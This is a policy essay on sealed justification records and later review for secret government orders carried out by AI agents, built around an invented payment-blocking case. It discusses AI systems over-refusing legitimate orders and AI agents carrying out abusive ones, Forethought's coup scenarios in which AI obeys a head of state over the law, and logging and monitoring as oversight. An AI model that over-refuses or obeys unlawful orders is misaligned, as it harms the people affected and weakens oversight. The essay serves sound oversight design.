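# Sealed justification records and later review for secret orders carried out by AI systems

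## Why a secret order is hard for an AI system to judge

A sealed justification record is a written statement of the reasons for a secret government order. The official who gives the order locks the statement away before anyone carries the order out, so that a court, an auditor or a review board can open it later. Governments already keep related records for wiretaps and covert operations. These records have a new use now that governments are giving tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as sending instructions to a bank, as well as answer questions. An agent may receive an order whose reasons it is not allowed to see. No complete scheme for sealing the reasons behind such orders seems to exist yet. Parts of one exist in surveillance law, the law on covert action, cryptography and studies of audits, but how they would work together for AI is mostly a matter of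 inference.

A secret order is an instruction whose reasons the issuing official withholds from the AI system that must carry it out. The rationale is the official's written statement of the facts, legal authority and purpose behind the order. A sealed record contains the order and the rationale, stored so that nobody can read them before review or alter them unnoticed. Prior approval requires a second authority to consent before the system acts. In deferred review, a reviewer examines the sealed record after the system has acted or begun to act.

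### How secrecy hides the reasons

President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sorts US secrets into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret according to the damage a leak would do. To read a file, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know, meaning that someone in the government has decided that this person requires the information for a particular official task. A clerk can freeze an account without knowing which informant pointed to it, so nobody tells the clerk. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, perhaps more strongly, because whatever an official types into it may also end up in memory files and backups, and become accessible to the contractor who runs the servers.

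The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. But an official who breaks that rule uses the same marking as one who follows it, and honest officials also classify things that don't need to be secret. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, hundreds of Pentagon officials have the authority to make the initial decision to classify information, and an Air Force notice of August 2026 linked their outdated tools to high error rates and frequent overclassification. Most of this is presumably carelessness, but it still makes a Secret marking weak evidence to an AI system that there is a good reason for an order.

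### The payments order

In an invented case, a security ministry runs an AI agent with access to the national payment system. An official instructs the agent to block all payments by a named shipping firm for 30 days and to tell no one, but gives no reason. In one version, the firm is paying for arms shipments, and the ministry knows this from an informant it would lose if the firm found out. In another, the firm only moves freight, and its owner funds the party that hopes to beat the government at the next election.

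In both versions, the agent receives the same words from the same account under the same classification. Investigating on its own would probably not tell it which version is true. A firm that buys weapons records them as port fees or spare parts, and an honest shipping firm often pays port fees in odd places. Asking other agencies would spread the secret the ministry wants to protect. Context might help a little, because a block on an opposition donor three weeks before an election looks worse than the same block in a year without one. But arms buyers can give money to parties too, and an official who knows which signs the agent looks for can avoid them.

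An agent can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate whether an order is abusive. The agent multiplies the odds of abuse before reading the order by a ratio, which is the probability that an abusive official would send this text divided by the probability that an honest one would. An abusive official can copy an honest one's wording, so the ratio is close to 1 and reading the order barely changes the odds.

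That leaves the agent, or rather the people who set its rules, with a choice among policies.

| Policy | Weapons version | Opposition version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The firm pays and the weapons move | No harm, unless the official finds another route |
| Obey | The ministry stops the payments | A lawful business cannot pay crews or suppliers for 30 days, and a party loses a donor |
| Obey only if a rationale has been sealed | The ministry stops the payments, after the time the writing takes | The official drops the order, or the block goes ahead and leaves a record for a reviewer to test |

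Let *p* be the share of secret orders that are abusive, *L* the loss when the agent refuses a legitimate one, and *H* the harm when it carries out an abusive one. Refusing every order causes an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L* per order, and obeying every order causes an average harm of *pH*. If one order in twenty is abusive, obeying does less damage on average unless *H* is more than 19 times *L*. Nobody can be confident about *p*, because the abusive orders are secret too.

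Requiring a sealed rationale changes the calculation by changing how officials behave. Suppose that a share *d* of abusive orders is never sent because the official will not put a reason in writing, and that writing and sealing the reason adds a burden of *c* per order. The average loss per order is then roughly *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + *c*, which is lower than under plain obedience when *pdH* is larger than *c*. If *d* is zero, the scheme prevents no abusive orders, and its whole value lies in what a reviewer can put right afterwards. That value could be considerable for the payments order, since a court can lift the block and compensate the firm, but it is close to nothing when the harm is irreversible.

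The ministry should sometimes show the agent its reasons, but an agent that reads "this firm finances arms shipments, source protected" cannot check the claim, and a dishonest official can type that sentence as easily as an honest one. Disclosure would expose only the clumsier lies and would add another place from which the secret could leak. Somebody with access to the underlying files has to check the claim, either beforehand (prior approval) or later (deferred review).

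### What goes missing with the human staff

Human officials also receive orders without reasons and mostly carry them out, so AI agents should not be compared with an ideal civil service. But some accountability is still lost when AI agents replace them. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that accountability rests in part on officials and soldiers who refuse plainly unlawful or undemocratic orders, or stall in carrying them out. Its example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and various military commanders refused orders during the crisis. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

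The South Korean case applies only partly to the payments order. Soldiers sent against a parliament can see what they are doing, and a commander can object without a secret briefing. Developers could train an AI system to refuse such orders, and Forethought wants them to. But a clerk who has to block a shipping firm's payments sees no comparable evidence of what the order is doing.

In the payments case, the human contribution is spread across several people. Blocking a firm's payments for a month by hand might take a lawyer, an analyst and someone who deals with the banks. One of them may have read about the owner in the newspaper. Another may want a signature or leave the file for a week, and any of them can testify later. Forethought describes this more generally as the friction of a large bureaucracy, which has historically limited the reach of governments and which AI could remove. With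 an AI agent, one official can order the payments blocked in a single message.

Better legal training for the agent would solve only part of this problem. Forethought's earlier report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), describes one scenario in which a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots that are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. In another, a popular president deploys AI systems across the executive branch that put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether actions are legal. A firm rule that the law comes first would fix much of what is wrong in both scenarios. Forethought's later post accordingly favours "law-following AI", meaning systems trained to follow the law and not merely their instructions, but lists as an open question how such a system should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal.

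That open question is what makes the payments order hard to judge. The same block can be lawful against an arms buyer and unlawful against a political donor, and the official has withheld the fact that distinguishes the two cases. An agent that refused whenever it could not establish legality would also refuse to block the arms buyer. Forethought acknowledges the general difficulty, saying it wants meaningful constraints on government models but not models that refuse too much.

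How near this is depends on the use. The coup report assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. The CIA's planned "AI coworkers" will help analysts draft and edit their judgements but will not do the thinking, according to remarks by the agency's deputy director reported in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). But the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov, and Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the US raid on Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro and in targeting during the fighting with Iran. None of these systems is an agent that carries out an unexplained order alone, but they are being put on the networks where such orders circulate.

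### Forethought's logs and flags

Forethought's proposed remedies for the United States rely heavily on records. Congress would require comprehensive logging of government use of AI and designate the logs as federal records, which agencies cannot destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally something like a congressional committee or the FISA court, which rules in secret on intelligence surveillance. Whistleblowers in national security agencies would gain more freedom to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, would gain capacity to audit AI in national security.

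One technical argument for logs is that AI systems write out their reasoning and create records as they work, so other AI systems can search those records for signs of trouble, which nobody can do with a human official's thoughts. The government or an oversight body would have to keep the logs, because contracts often require zero data retention, which leaves the company that supplied the model with nothing to inspect.

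Such a log would be useful for the payments order because it would show an investigator who gave the order, when, and which payments the agent blocked. It would not show the reason, because the official never supplied one. Both versions of the story leave the same entry, so software that checks only the log has to flag both or neither. If it flags both and an investigator questions the official a year later, the official has had a year to think of a reason. A sealed rationale requires the official to commit to one account of the facts before knowing what an investigator will find.

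Forethought's proposals also differ from a sealed-rationale scheme in that the agent would act even if no one had written anything down. The post does not specify who would stop the agency that keeps the logs from altering them, or when a reviewer would have to look at an order that no software had flagged. However, the post is a list of ideas for others to develop. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, for example, has proposed a statute on high-risk AI.

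### US rules in force and pending

None of the main public US rules on classified AI use requires an agency to log each order it gives an AI system or record the reasons for it. The central document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (White House, 2024), which had coupled the use of AI in national security with the protection of human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Under NSPM-11, agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for this. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Monitoring implies some kind of record-keeping, but the memorandum does not explicitly require it.

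Such a duty may appear in another document. The memorandum called for two documents within 90 days: a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex. That deadline passed in early September. It is unclear whether the policy has been released, and the public cannot read the annex. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions.

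The White House memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. On a plain reading, a vendor could not on its own make its system wait for a sealed record before acting, so the government would have to adopt that condition.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), dates from the same week but deals with cyber defence and early government access to new models. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not require agencies to log their own use of AI. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the White House's current plan to keep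 the access framework secret.

Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026, which Lawfare notes became law in December 2025, requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its lawfulness and accountability. It also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives its internal directive on autonomous weapons, why it did so, and how long it expects the waiver to last. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomed both provisions but called the framework for intelligence agencies thin compared with the 2024 memorandum. An agency could comply fully with these provisions and still have no record of why an official gave a particular order.

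A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages real-time monitoring of AI, but it does not have the force of a department instruction. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they are a small sample of more than 300.

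The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would explicitly require logging. Before the Pentagon deployed a "high-consequence" AI application, a category that includes support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations, a very senior official would have to determine in writing that it met a list of requirements. One of them is logging, auditability and record retention good enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review. Congress would get notice 15 days before the first deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours after it, with an explanation of why the delay was necessary.

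The bill combines written prior approval with a short allowance for late notice, but both apply to categories of application. Once the Pentagon had approved a system, an official could give it any number of secret orders without a rationale for each. The bill also covers only the Department of Defense, so a payments order from a finance or interior ministry would fall outside it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors but would not address the orders that officials give.

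The defence bill is the most likely vehicle for any of this, because Congress passes one every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* urges lawmakers to write the accountability terms of NSPM-11 into the coming defence and intelligence legislation. In mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the fiscal 2027 bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats take over both chambers in January and that many of them have promised to investigate AI companies and government technology. Unless Gillibrand's bill passes before the outgoing Congress ends, alone or as part of the defence bill, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

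## Which orders can wait for review and which cannot

Later review can do little about irreversible harm, so the designers of a scheme must first decide which secret orders can go ahead with only a sealed record. They must classify each order separately. Gillibrand's bill classifies whole AI applications, which is too coarse for this purpose because a single agent on the national payment system could delay one transfer by an hour or drive a company into bankruptcy.

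### The sorting rule

Whether an order can wait for review depends mostly on whether anyone can undo its harm, how large that harm could be, and whether there is time to ask a second authority.

An order counts as reversible if someone can name in advance a step that would return the people affected to roughly where they were, and that step will still work when the reviewer gets to it. An order to block a payment usually qualifies because the payment can be unblocked later. An order to delete a file that has no backup does not qualify. Many orders are only partly reversible. For example, the ministry can release the shipping firm's money, but it cannot give back a contract that the firm lost in the meantime.

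Size matters even for reversible orders, because blocking every account in a city for a day would do damage that no court could undo. An official can also renew a 30-day block eleven times, and an AI agent can carry out ten thousand small orders in an afternoon, so any limit on size should apply to the combined orders against each target and the combined orders from each official.

There is time to ask the second authority if it can answer while the order is still useful. For example, if the weapons leave port on Friday and a duty judge answers within three hours, an official who writes the order on Wednesday can ask first.

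Together these facts give a rule with four outcomes:

1. If the harm is small and reversible, the AI system acts as soon as the official has sealed a record, and a reviewer looks at it later.
2. If the harm is large or irreversible and there is time to ask, the system waits for prior approval.
3. If the harm is large or irreversible and time is short, the system carries out only the part that it can undo until the second authority answers.
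4. If even that would defeat the purpose, the order goes through a separate emergency procedure.

The reasoning behind the rule extends the earlier arithmetic, where *p* was the share of secret orders that are abusive and *H* the harm from carrying one out. Let *U* be the irreparable part of *H*. Suppose a second authority detects the same share *s* of abusive orders whether it reviews them before or after they are carried out. Reviewing them beforehand also prevents the irreparable harm, an average of *psU* per order. If *w* is the combined burden of waiting and the approver's time per order, prior approval is better when *psU* is larger than *w*. With one abusive order in twenty and half of them detected, *U* has to be more than 40 times *w*. The irreparable harm from delaying a transfer by an hour is far below that threshold, while the harm from a missile strike on the wrong house is far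 above it.

Assuming that *s* is the same before and after is a simplification. A reviewer who opens the record a month later knows what happened, while someone approving the order beforehand hears mostly the official's side. But the reviewer may hesitate to condemn something that is already done.

An AI agent can do much of this sorting without seeing the rationale, because the sorting depends almost entirely on what the order does, not why it was issued. It would sort both versions of the payments order the same way, which is correct because the rule has to protect the firm in case it is innocent. When the agent lacks information it needs, such as how much cash the firm holds, it should treat the order as irreversible. The issuing official should not do the sorting, because that official has a strong incentive to describe the order as harmless and urgent.

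### Controls before and after an act

Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law. A state can set safety rules for a chemical store and inspect it, or it can let victims sue the owner after a leak. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide which works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

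The two middle conditions limit what later penalties can achieve. Suppose the owner spends *x* on precautions, which lowers the probability of an accident to *a*(*x*), and an accident causes harm *H*. Society does best when the owner minimizes *x* + *a*(*x*)*H*. But an owner who can pay at most *y*, and who expects victims to sue successfully with probability *q*, minimizes *x* + *q* × *a*(*x*) × min(*H*, *y*), where min means the smaller of the two amounts. The two sums match only if a successful lawsuit is certain and the owner can pay for all the harm. If a leak would do $10 million of damage, the owner has $1 million and one lawsuit in five succeeds, the owner can expect to pay $200,000 for a leak, or 2% of the harm. Higher legal damages would not change this, because the owner already cannot pay the full amount.

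Regulation, by contrast, goes wrong because the regulator doesn't know each site well and will be too strict with some owners and too lenient with others. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Shavell thinks direct constraints are justified for activities that states already regulate heavily, especially those that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

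Much of this also applies to officials. Few officials could compensate a shipping firm for a month of lost business, let alone a city for a power cut. The state can pay, but then taxpayers bear the cost and the official's incentives barely change. Officials can also lose their career, pension or liberty, and the threat of prison probably deters most people more than a fine. But these penalties have a maximum too, so someone who already faces life in prison for one unlawful killing risks little more by ordering a second.

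Secrecy does harm mostly by lowering *q*. People who live near a chemical leak can smell it, but a firm whose payments fail sees an error message from its bank and may never learn that a ministry caused the failure. Victims who have been killed cannot sue. A sealed record could raise *q* considerably, because the reviewer would not have to wait for a victim to complain. Immunity and pardons can lower it again.

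Deferred review makes better use of what officials know and takes fewer resources than prior approval. The official who handles an informant knows more about the case than a judge who gets a call at two in the morning. Prior approval also takes time and staff for every order, honest or not, while later review can concentrate on a sample of minor orders and on those that went wrong. These are good reasons to defer review of thousands of small, reversible orders. They are weaker for a handful of grave orders, because a cleared approver can read the whole file on each one, while no safety regulator can examine every chemical store in the country that closely.

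The analogy is imperfect because Shavell's analysis concerns accidents, where the wrongdoer saves money by being careless. An official who blocks a political donor's payments intends the harm, and may expect to gain control of the offices that would impose the penalty. An honest official, by contrast, gets little of the benefit from stopping an arms shipment but could bear the whole penalty for a mistake, so harsh sanctions may make her too timid. Prior approval can stop the dishonest official and lets the honest one share responsibility for the decision.

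### Povey's optimistic security

In computer security, an approach called optimistic security lets users act first and answer for it later. Povey (1999), who proposes it in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of a user who comes in early to print a proposal, finds that someone has changed the printer's settings, and cannot reach the administrator. Normal access rules would stop the user from fixing the settings, and the proposal would be late. Optimistic security lets such requests through on the assumption that most are legitimate.

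It does not let everything through. Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the system always permits, dangerous ones, which it always blocks, and questionable ones, which exceed the user's normal permissions but may have a good reason. A user may take a questionable action only if the following conditions hold:

- Somebody has certified in advance a procedure that will return the data to a valid state.
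- The system has authenticated the user, and an administrator has authorised that user for this kind of action.
- The system writes to a log that users can add to but not edit, and the entry contains everything needed to reconstruct the action and reverse it.

Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system, called tudo, that recorded enough about file changes for an administrator to undo them.

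In the payments case, the operators of the payment system would similarly test the unblocking command and file it with the order before the agent blocked anything. The agent would refuse any type of order for which nobody had certified a way to reverse it. This is stricter than requiring the official to promise that the harm is temporary, and it defines "reversible" in a way that software can check.

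The approach also depends on assumptions that fit a workplace better than a security ministry. Povey assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need to exceed their permissions, and that an administrator can recover from the damage. He thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits in accounting and financial systems, and he saw more promise in collaborative work under time pressure, such as health care. The payments order is a financial transaction under time pressure, so his advice gives reasons both for and against using the approach here. The harm from a bad printer setting mostly stays inside the machine, but when an agent blocks a payment, a crew goes home unpaid and a supplier finds another customer, and restoring the database entry will not bring either of them back.

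Many hospitals use a related method, "break the glass", in which a doctor can override the access rules for a patient's file but has to account for it afterwards. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, describe it as an attempt to give people enough access to do their jobs without inviting breaches, and say that gaps remain in the technique. It doesn't meet Povey's condition that the act be reversible, because a doctor can't unread a file. Hospitals accept this because the patient might otherwise die, and they rely on the threat of discipline instead.

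### Lethal force before outside review

Killing someone cannot be reversed, yet the US government has repeatedly used lethal force first and faced outside review later. Three cases show what such review can still change. People made the decisions in all three, so the cases provide evidence about review but little about AI systems.

Anwar al-Awlaki was an American cleric in Yemen whom US officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. On 16 July 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, signed a memo concluding that the government could lawfully kill him. His father sued to prevent the killing, but a judge dismissed the case that December, partly on the ground that courts could not decide such a question. A CIA drone killed al-Awlaki on 30 September 2011, along with Samir Khan, another American, whom officials later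 said they had not specifically targeted.

The *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to obtain the legal reasoning and lost in January 2013. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2014, largely because officials had already described the reasoning in public. The court published a redacted memo on 23 June 2014, two years and nine months after the killing. Lawyers could then debate the reasoning, but the court had withheld much of the section on the facts, so outsiders still could not judge the intelligence against al-Awlaki. Another judge had dismissed the families' claim for damages in April 2014, and no official was punished. The memo's author, David Barron, became a federal appeals judge in May 2014, after the White House had let senators read the memo and agreed to release it. The Senate's power over his appointment may have contributed as much to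 the disclosure as the lawsuit did.

In Kabul, outside scrutiny worked much faster. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, a US drone fired on a white Toyota that analysts had followed for about eight hours. The military said it had stopped another bomber, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous". Reporters visited the site, interviewed relatives and obtained security camera footage. Nineteen days after the strike, the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been carrying water containers.

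The Air Force's inspector general reported on 3 November. He found mistakes but no violation of law, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and recommended that strike teams take steps to counter that bias and check more carefully for civilians. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan, and in August 2022, after this and other cases, Austin ordered a department-wide plan to reduce civilian harm. Review corrected the public account and changed some procedures. It did so quickly because journalists could reach the wreck and the neighbours, which they could not have done after a strike at sea in the Pacific.

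The third case is still going on. New York federal judge Engelmayer writes in *Opinion & Order* (2026) that President Trump issued a directive on 25 July 2025 authorising military force against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorist organisations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats on 5 August, the first strike came on 2 September, and the OLC issued its memo on the legal authority for the strikes on 5 September. The government had 39 days between the directive and the first strike in which to finish the memo. Its lawyers may well have given oral advice before the strike. But Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reports that during the first attack the military fired again at two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and a memo written afterwards cannot prove what officials believed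 beforehand. No public evidence shows that the second strike influenced the memo, but a rationale sealed on 1 September would have removed any doubt about what officials believed before the attack.

The campaign has continued through every review. A strike on 30 November 2026 brought the death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and is acting in lawful self-defence, but Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, wrote in September that the strikes "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity", according to the Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026).

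Congress has had access to the memo. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, said in April 2026 that he had gone through the files on roughly the first 46 strikes and found a "profound mismatch" with the memo's assumptions, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon's internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. A reviewer of a sealed record would do much the same, comparing the stated reasons with what happened. But Kaine could not order anyone to stop, and the public cannot check his reading.

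In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general opened an evaluation of whether the military followed its own targeting procedure in the boat strikes. The evaluation does not cover whether the strikes were legal and has no announced end date, the Associated Press reports. The Pentagon counted no civilian casualties from the strikes in its latest report on civilian casualties, according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026).

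In the court case over the memo, Engelmayer ruled on 30 September 2026 that the government had been using it as its "working law" and so could not keep it secret as mere legal advice. The ACLU, a plaintiff, welcomed the ruling in *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). But the memo might still qualify for the privilege that covers advice to a president, depending on how widely officials had shared it. The judge asked for a list of everyone who had seen it, when and why, and the government objected to giving him that list even in private. He rejected the objection on 27 October and gave the government 14 days to submit the list confidentially, as ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026) reports. By early December he was still weighing whether the privilege applied, according to CBS News' *Justice Department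 withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

Survivors and relatives have filed two lawsuits over individual strikes. On 18 November an advocacy group also filed a bar complaint against T. Elliot Gaiser, who signed the memo and, like Barron before him, has been nominated for a federal judgeship. A Republican senator has blocked Gaiser's nomination, but Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* reports that the senator's stated objections are that Gaiser is not from Texas and has little trial experience. After 15 months, outside review has neither stopped the strikes nor led to the memo's publication.

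### Four ways to handle an irreversible order

The most direct remedy is prior approval by a second person cleared to read the underlying files. The al-Awlaki memo shows a weakness in how governments sometimes do this. Its author worked for the president who wanted to act, and had to rely on facts that the intelligence agencies supplied. An approver for secret orders to AI systems should not report to the issuing official, and should see the informant's report or at least be able to question whoever handles the informant. A second copy of the AI system could not fill this role, because it would read the same unexplained order and probably make the same mistake.

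Staged execution splits the order so that the harmless steps come first. A government that seizes a ship can hold it in port, then take ownership, then sell it, and only the sale is very hard to reverse. An AI agent in a cyber operation could gain access to a hostile server on the official's order, then wait for approval before damaging anything. The method fails if the early steps reveal the secret, or if officials treat the last approval as a formality because so much work has gone into the operation.

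A reversible substitute achieves most of an order's purpose by milder means. If an official wants a server wiped, the agent can copy it and disconnect it instead, and soldiers can detain a suspect instead of shooting them. In the boat campaign, between 28 August and 16 September 2026, US forces stopped eight Ecuadorian fishing vessels that they described as floating fuel stations for smugglers, removed the crews and destroyed the boats. A security agreement with Ecuador barred the United States from blowing up boats with people on board, according to *Utterly innocent* (Prager, 2026), so Ecuador had in effect insisted on the substitute.

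Because the crews were alive, courts could test the accusation. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian Courts Expose Flaws in US High-Seas Arrests* (2026) counts 160 crew members. By mid-November, 110 were free without charges, including 40 acquitted by judges, and 50 were awaiting trial. In one case the prosecution's own witnesses testified that nobody had found anything illicit on board. Prager cites a *New York Times* report of 1 December that all the men are now free. The remaining cases may have collapsed in between, or the newspaper may be counting men released before trial.

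During the same quarter, the military killed 13 people in four lethal strikes, also citing intelligence that it did not publish, according to a summary of an inspector general's report in Bureaucracy Times' *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats* (2026). If the intelligence on those boats was as weak as the court cases suggest it was for the fishing vessels, nobody will find out from a trial. The comparison is imperfect because a speedboat is a different target from a fishing vessel, and an acquittal may only mean that the United States would not share its secrets with Ecuadorian prosecutors.

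The substitute was also only partly reversible. The military sank the boats, which were the crews' livelihood and possibly the best evidence for either side. It did not explain in its report to Congress what it had preserved. Prager repeats allegations that US forces beat and tortured some of the men.

A short hold is the weakest of the four remedies. The agent prepares everything, notifies a duty officer and goes ahead after, say, six hours unless the officer objects. Because no reply is needed, a hold is faster and takes less work than prior approval, but it is useless when the officer is asleep or overloaded. It probably works best for orders near the border between reversible and irreversible, where a colleague would notice an obvious mistake.

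### When there is no time to ask

Some emergency orders cannot wait for review. If a hijacked aircraft is ten minutes from a city, there is no time to consult anyone and no milder version of shooting it down. A rule requiring prior approval in every case would sometimes lead to the deaths of the people it was meant to protect, and officials would learn to bypass it.

Approval for orders that cannot wait for review should come before the emergency. A second authority can decide then which kinds of emergency justify which responses, so the official on duty only has to judge whether one of those emergencies is happening. An AI system should require a named human to declare the emergency, and the declaration should trigger review within hours. It should also expire, so that one claim of urgency cannot justify a series of attacks over many months.

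Officials will tend to see emergencies where there are none. In Kabul, analysts watched the car for about eight hours, long enough for someone outside the team to look at the video and ask what else a man loading containers might be doing. The fear of another bombing was real, and would have been correct three days earlier, but the sense of urgency was part of the error. Officials had even more time with the boat campaign, which they prepared for more than five weeks before the first strike. A reasonable default is to assume that officials who had time to plan an operation also had time to ask about it.

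### What compensation and sanctions can repair

When prior control fails, money can repair some of the damage. A court can award the shipping firm interest, its extra costs and the estimated value of its lost contracts. The state should pay without waiting to establish guilt, since an innocent firm loses as much through an honest mistake as through an abuse. When people die, payment helps only the survivors, as with the offer to the Ahmadi family. Other harms, such as damage to an election, have no sensible price. Courts occasionally order a new election, as Austria's constitutional court did in 2016, but they would rarely do so because one donor's payments were missing for a month.

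Dismissing an official stops them from abusing the same power again, and convicting them can deter others, but neither sanction restores anything the victim lost.

The payments order shows how an order that can wait for review may become one that cannot while the agent is carrying it out. Suppose the firm has enough cash for 18 days of wages and fuel. On day 5, the ministry can still repair the harm by lifting the block and paying interest. By day 25, the crews have left, the lenders have called in their loans and the firm is insolvent, so a judge who lifts the block would be helping the creditors. An election on day 15 would move the point of no return to before the vote. One sealed record should therefore not be enough for the official to block payments for 30 days. The agent could instead block them for ten days and let the block lapse unless a second authority renews it. It could also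 let wages through during the block, though the firm might disguise a payment for weapons as payroll.

The table applies the rule to this order and five other invented ones.

| Order to the AI system | Can anyone undo the harm? | Likely size, and time to ask | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one container in port for 48 hours | Yes, unless the goods spoil | Small; a few hours | Act on a sealed record, with deferred review |
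| Block the shipping firm's payments for 30 days | At first, but not once the firm fails or the election has passed | Large for the firm; usually a day or more | Act on a sealed record for ten days; prior approval for any extension |
| Copy and read a journalist's mailbox | The agent can delete the copy, but nobody can unread it | Serious, also for the journalist's sources; hours or days | Copy the mailbox and lock it; prior approval before anyone reads it |
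| Wipe a server that is spreading attack software | No, if it holds the only copy of other people's data | Unknown; minutes to hours | Disconnect the server and copy it; prior approval before deletion |
| Fire on a car that analysts have followed for eight hours | No | Deaths; enough time to ask | Prior approval by a second cleared person who has seen the video |
| Jam a drone that is flying at a full stadium | No, since it may crash into people | Possible deaths either way; seconds | Emergency rule approved in advance, declared by a named human, with review the same day |

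## What the written rationale must contain

If an AI agent may block the shipping firm's payments for ten days on a sealed record alone, the rationale in that record must make claims that a reviewer can test later. The closest working model is the finding, a document that a US president must approve before any agency carries out a covert action. A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. A finding covers a whole operation, while a rationale would cover a single order, but both record who ordered a secret act, and why, before the outcome is known.

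### From deniable approvals to written findings

In the early Cold War, officials preferred not to put the rationale for covert operations in writing. A 1948 National Security Council directive required the CIA to plan these operations so that the government could plausibly deny responsibility for them. Officials also kept the president's name out of the files. When a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975, it could not establish whether any president had approved the CIA's plots to kill Fidel Castro. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service (2019) described early notifications to Congress as oral, often cursory, and limited to senior committee members and one or two of their staff.

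The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974, which followed press reports about CIA operations in Chile, made deniability harder. It barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion". But the amendment did not require the president to put the finding in writing, and it covered only the CIA.

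Both gaps mattered in the Iran-Contra affair. In August and September 1985, Israel shipped American missiles to Iran. The shipments were supposed to help free American hostages in Lebanon. President Reagan's national security adviser later testified that Reagan had approved the first shipment orally. Reagan told the commission investigating the affair that he had approved it beforehand, then that he had not, and finally that he could not remember.

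In November 1985 the CIA helped with another shipment without a finding. Its deputy director, John McMahon, insisted on one afterwards, and on 5 December Reagan signed a text that ratified what officials had already done. On 17 January 1986 he signed another finding for further missile transfers and ordered the CIA's director, William Casey, not to tell Congress. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey agreed to give the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee prior notice whenever an ongoing operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time, but he did not mention the missiles.

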